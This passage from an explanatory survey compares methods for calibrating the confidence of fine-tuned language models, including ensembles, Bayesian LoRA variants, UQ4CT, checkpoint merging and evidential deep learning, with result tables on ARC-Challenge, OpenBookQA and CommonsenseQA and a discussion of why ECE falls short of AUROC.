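An ensemble averages the probabilities from several copies of a model, so its confidence falls only where the copies disagree. If one copy gives A 99% and another gives B 99%, each answer averages about 50%, but if both give A 99%, the average stays at 99%. An ensemble can therefore in principle help identify mistakes that a single temperature can't. But training and running M copies takes M times the computing, and copies that start from the same pre-trained weights may make the same confident mistakes. Results on OpenBookQA are mixed. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, an ensemble of three copies of Llama3-8B cut ECE from 11.2 points to 6.0 and raised accuracy from 84.8% to 88.0%, but in Niu and colleagues' experiments with Llama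 3.1 8B, an ensemble raised ECE from 7.3 points to 8.6.

Bayesian methods average over many nearby versions of one model. Laplace-LoRA takes the LoRA weights after training and places a bell-shaped distribution around them, which is wider in directions where changing the weights affects the training loss less. BLoB learns the centre and width of such a distribution during fine-tuning, then draws N sets of weights and averages their predictions. Each question therefore takes N passes through the model, or ten if N is 10.

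Niu and colleagues' own method, UQ4CT, needs one pass. Each layer has several LoRA adapters, and a small router gives each adapter a weight and uses the two with the highest weights. The average total weight of those two across all layers, r, serves as a measure of confidence, and training adds a squared penalty:

loss = cross-entropy + balancing term + (correct − r)²

where "correct" is 1 if the model's answer to the training question is right and 0 if it is wrong. (The balancing term stops the router from always using the same adapters.) Over the whole population of questions, the penalty is lowest when r equals the chance of being right. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with ECE in percentage points:

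| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE, ARC-Challenge | ECE, OpenBookQA | ECE, ClimateQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 78.2% | 14.1 | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Ensemble | 78.8% | 13.7 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 78.0% | 8.9 | 12.0 | 11.5 |
| BLoB, centre only | 79.4% | 11.3 | 6.8 | 12.7 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 80.1% | 6.8 | 3.8 | 12.0 |
| UQ4CT | 79.6% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 9.4 |

BLoB's improvement comes mostly from the averaging, while UQ4CT's comes from the penalty. Without the penalty, the same set of adapters had an ECE of 13.7 points on ARC-Challenge. On OpenBookQA and ClimateQA, UQ4CT's lead over BLoB with ten samples is no larger than the variation between runs. Both methods used about 7.5% more peak memory than ordinary LoRA.

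UQ4CT has the same weakness as the penalty in Xiao and colleagues' RCFT, because its "correct" term is based on the training questions. Once the model has memorised them, "correct" is always 1 and the penalty pushes r towards certainty, so more epochs could undo some of the benefit. Performance on unfamiliar subjects is also limited. After training on OpenBookQA, UQ4CT lowered ECE on law questions from 29.3 points to 18.1, which is still poor for a model that answered only 45% of them correctly.

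Merging checkpoints gives some of the benefit of an ensemble without the cost of running several models. Ruan and colleagues averaged the changes that training had made to the weights by epochs 3 and 10:

merged weights = original weights + ½ × (change by epoch 3 + change by epoch 10)

The merged model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, 2.1 points above the better of the two checkpoints. Its average on the six unfamiliar sets was 61.4%, also higher than either checkpoint's. Merging two checkpoints trained with the reweighted loss raised that average to 62.5%. Merging looks like an easy way to improve accuracy, since it needs only a saved early checkpoint and no further training, but Ruan and colleagues didn't report the merged models' ECE.

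### Counting evidence

Evidential methods change how the model turns its output into probabilities. Instead of applying a softmax, the model gives each of the K options an amount of evidence e_k that can't be negative, and the probability is

p_k = (e_k + 1) / (total evidence + K)

With no evidence, each of four options gets a probability of 25%. With 9 units of evidence for D and none for the others, D gets 10/13, or 77%, and it takes 96 units to reach 97%. The output can therefore show when the model has little evidence. However, the model can still assign too much evidence to its training answers. IB-EDL adds an "information bottleneck", a penalty that limits how much the evidence can depend on details of the input.

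### One comparison on Llama3-8B

Xie and colleagues tested many of these methods on the same model, Llama3-8B. The first three columns below are for training and testing on ARC-Challenge. The last two are for a harder case, training on ARC-Easy and testing on the everyday questions in CommonsenseQA. The MIT method trains on weighted blends of pairs of examples. ECE is in percentage points.

| Method | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge | ECE | Adaptive ECE | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | ECE, CommonsenseQA |
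|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.3% | 17.2 | 17.1 | 72.1% | 25.4 |
| Label smoothing | 79.8% | 15.2 | 15.5 | 72.2% | 21.8 |
| Focal loss | 80.9% | 13.0 | 12.9 | 72.9% | 19.5 |
| MIT | 81.3% | 6.5 | 7.1 | 73.4% | 21.8 |
| Evidential (EDL) | 80.2% | 11.3 | 13.3 | 72.5% | 18.4 |
| IB-EDL | 81.0% | 4.0 | 10.0 | 72.2% | 16.1 |
| EUA-Cal | 80.9% | 3.6 | 4.2 | 73.1% | 12.5 |

IB-EDL and EUA-Cal have nearly the same ordinary ECE on ARC-Challenge, but they differ clearly in adaptive ECE, which uses bins with equal numbers of answers. IB-EDL probably has overconfident and underconfident answers in the same equal-width bins of ordinary ECE, where their errors cancel. EUA-Cal's adaptive ECE of 4.2 points may be mostly noise, because even a perfectly calibrated model would score roughly 3 to 4 points with 20 bins of about 59 answers each.

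No method stays well calibrated on CommonsenseQA. EUA-Cal halves the calibration error, but its average confidence is still about 86%, while 73% of its answers are right. MIT loses most of its advantage. A method can also lower accuracy on unfamiliar questions. When trained on ARC-Easy and tested on ARC-Challenge, EUA-Cal got 77.6% right, compared with 79.8% for ordinary training.

EUA-Cal's developers ran this comparison, and some of their choices favoured their own method. They picked its α and β from a range, but gave label smoothing and focal loss one fixed setting each. They did not include temperature scaling, Laplace-LoRA, BLoB or CogCalib. CogCalib may be about as good as EUA-Cal, since its best ECE on ARC-Challenge was 4.2 points from a similar starting error. However, the two papers used different versions of Llama3-8B and different numbers of bins to calculate ECE.

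The ranking of the methods also changes with the model. For Qwen3-8B-Base on ARC-Challenge, IB-EDL had an ECE of 8.3 points, slightly worse than ordinary training (8.1), while focal loss had 3.3 and EUA-Cal 2.0. For Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Easy, plain label smoothing (3.0) did slightly better than EUA-Cal (3.4). EUA-Cal is the most consistent method in these tests, but independent researchers would need to repeat them with well-tuned alternatives to confirm this.

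### Is lower ECE enough?

A lower ECE helps when people or software treat confidence as a probability, as the company in the customer-service example does. But even after correction, the late checkpoint's confidences were less useful to the company than the early checkpoint's, which were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

ECE can't detect this difference. If a developer gave every ARC-Challenge test answer the same confidence, equal to Llama3-8B's accuracy on the 299 validation questions, the ECE would be around 2 points, lower than any method's in the table, but the AUROC would be 0.5.

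Xie and colleagues don't report how well confidence separates their language models' right answers from wrong ones. Their closest result is for image networks, where EUA-Cal raised the AUROC for telling familiar kinds of photographs from unfamiliar ones by 0.013 on average. EUA-Cal could still improve the separation in language models, because it restrains confidence most on questions that were hard for the early model. Averaging over weights could also help, for the reason given above.

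One check is to fit a temperature to both the ordinary model and the new one before comparing them. Mukhoti and colleagues did this in 2020 for an image classifier on CIFAR-100, using a version of focal loss that sets γ separately for each example. Before temperature scaling, ECE was 17.5 points with ordinary training and 4.5 with focal loss. Afterwards, the figures were 3.4 and 2.0, so temperature scaling removed most of the difference. Running the same test on fine-tuned language models, and also measuring AUROC and loss, would show whether the newer methods preserve information about which answers are wrong or mainly make the logits smaller.
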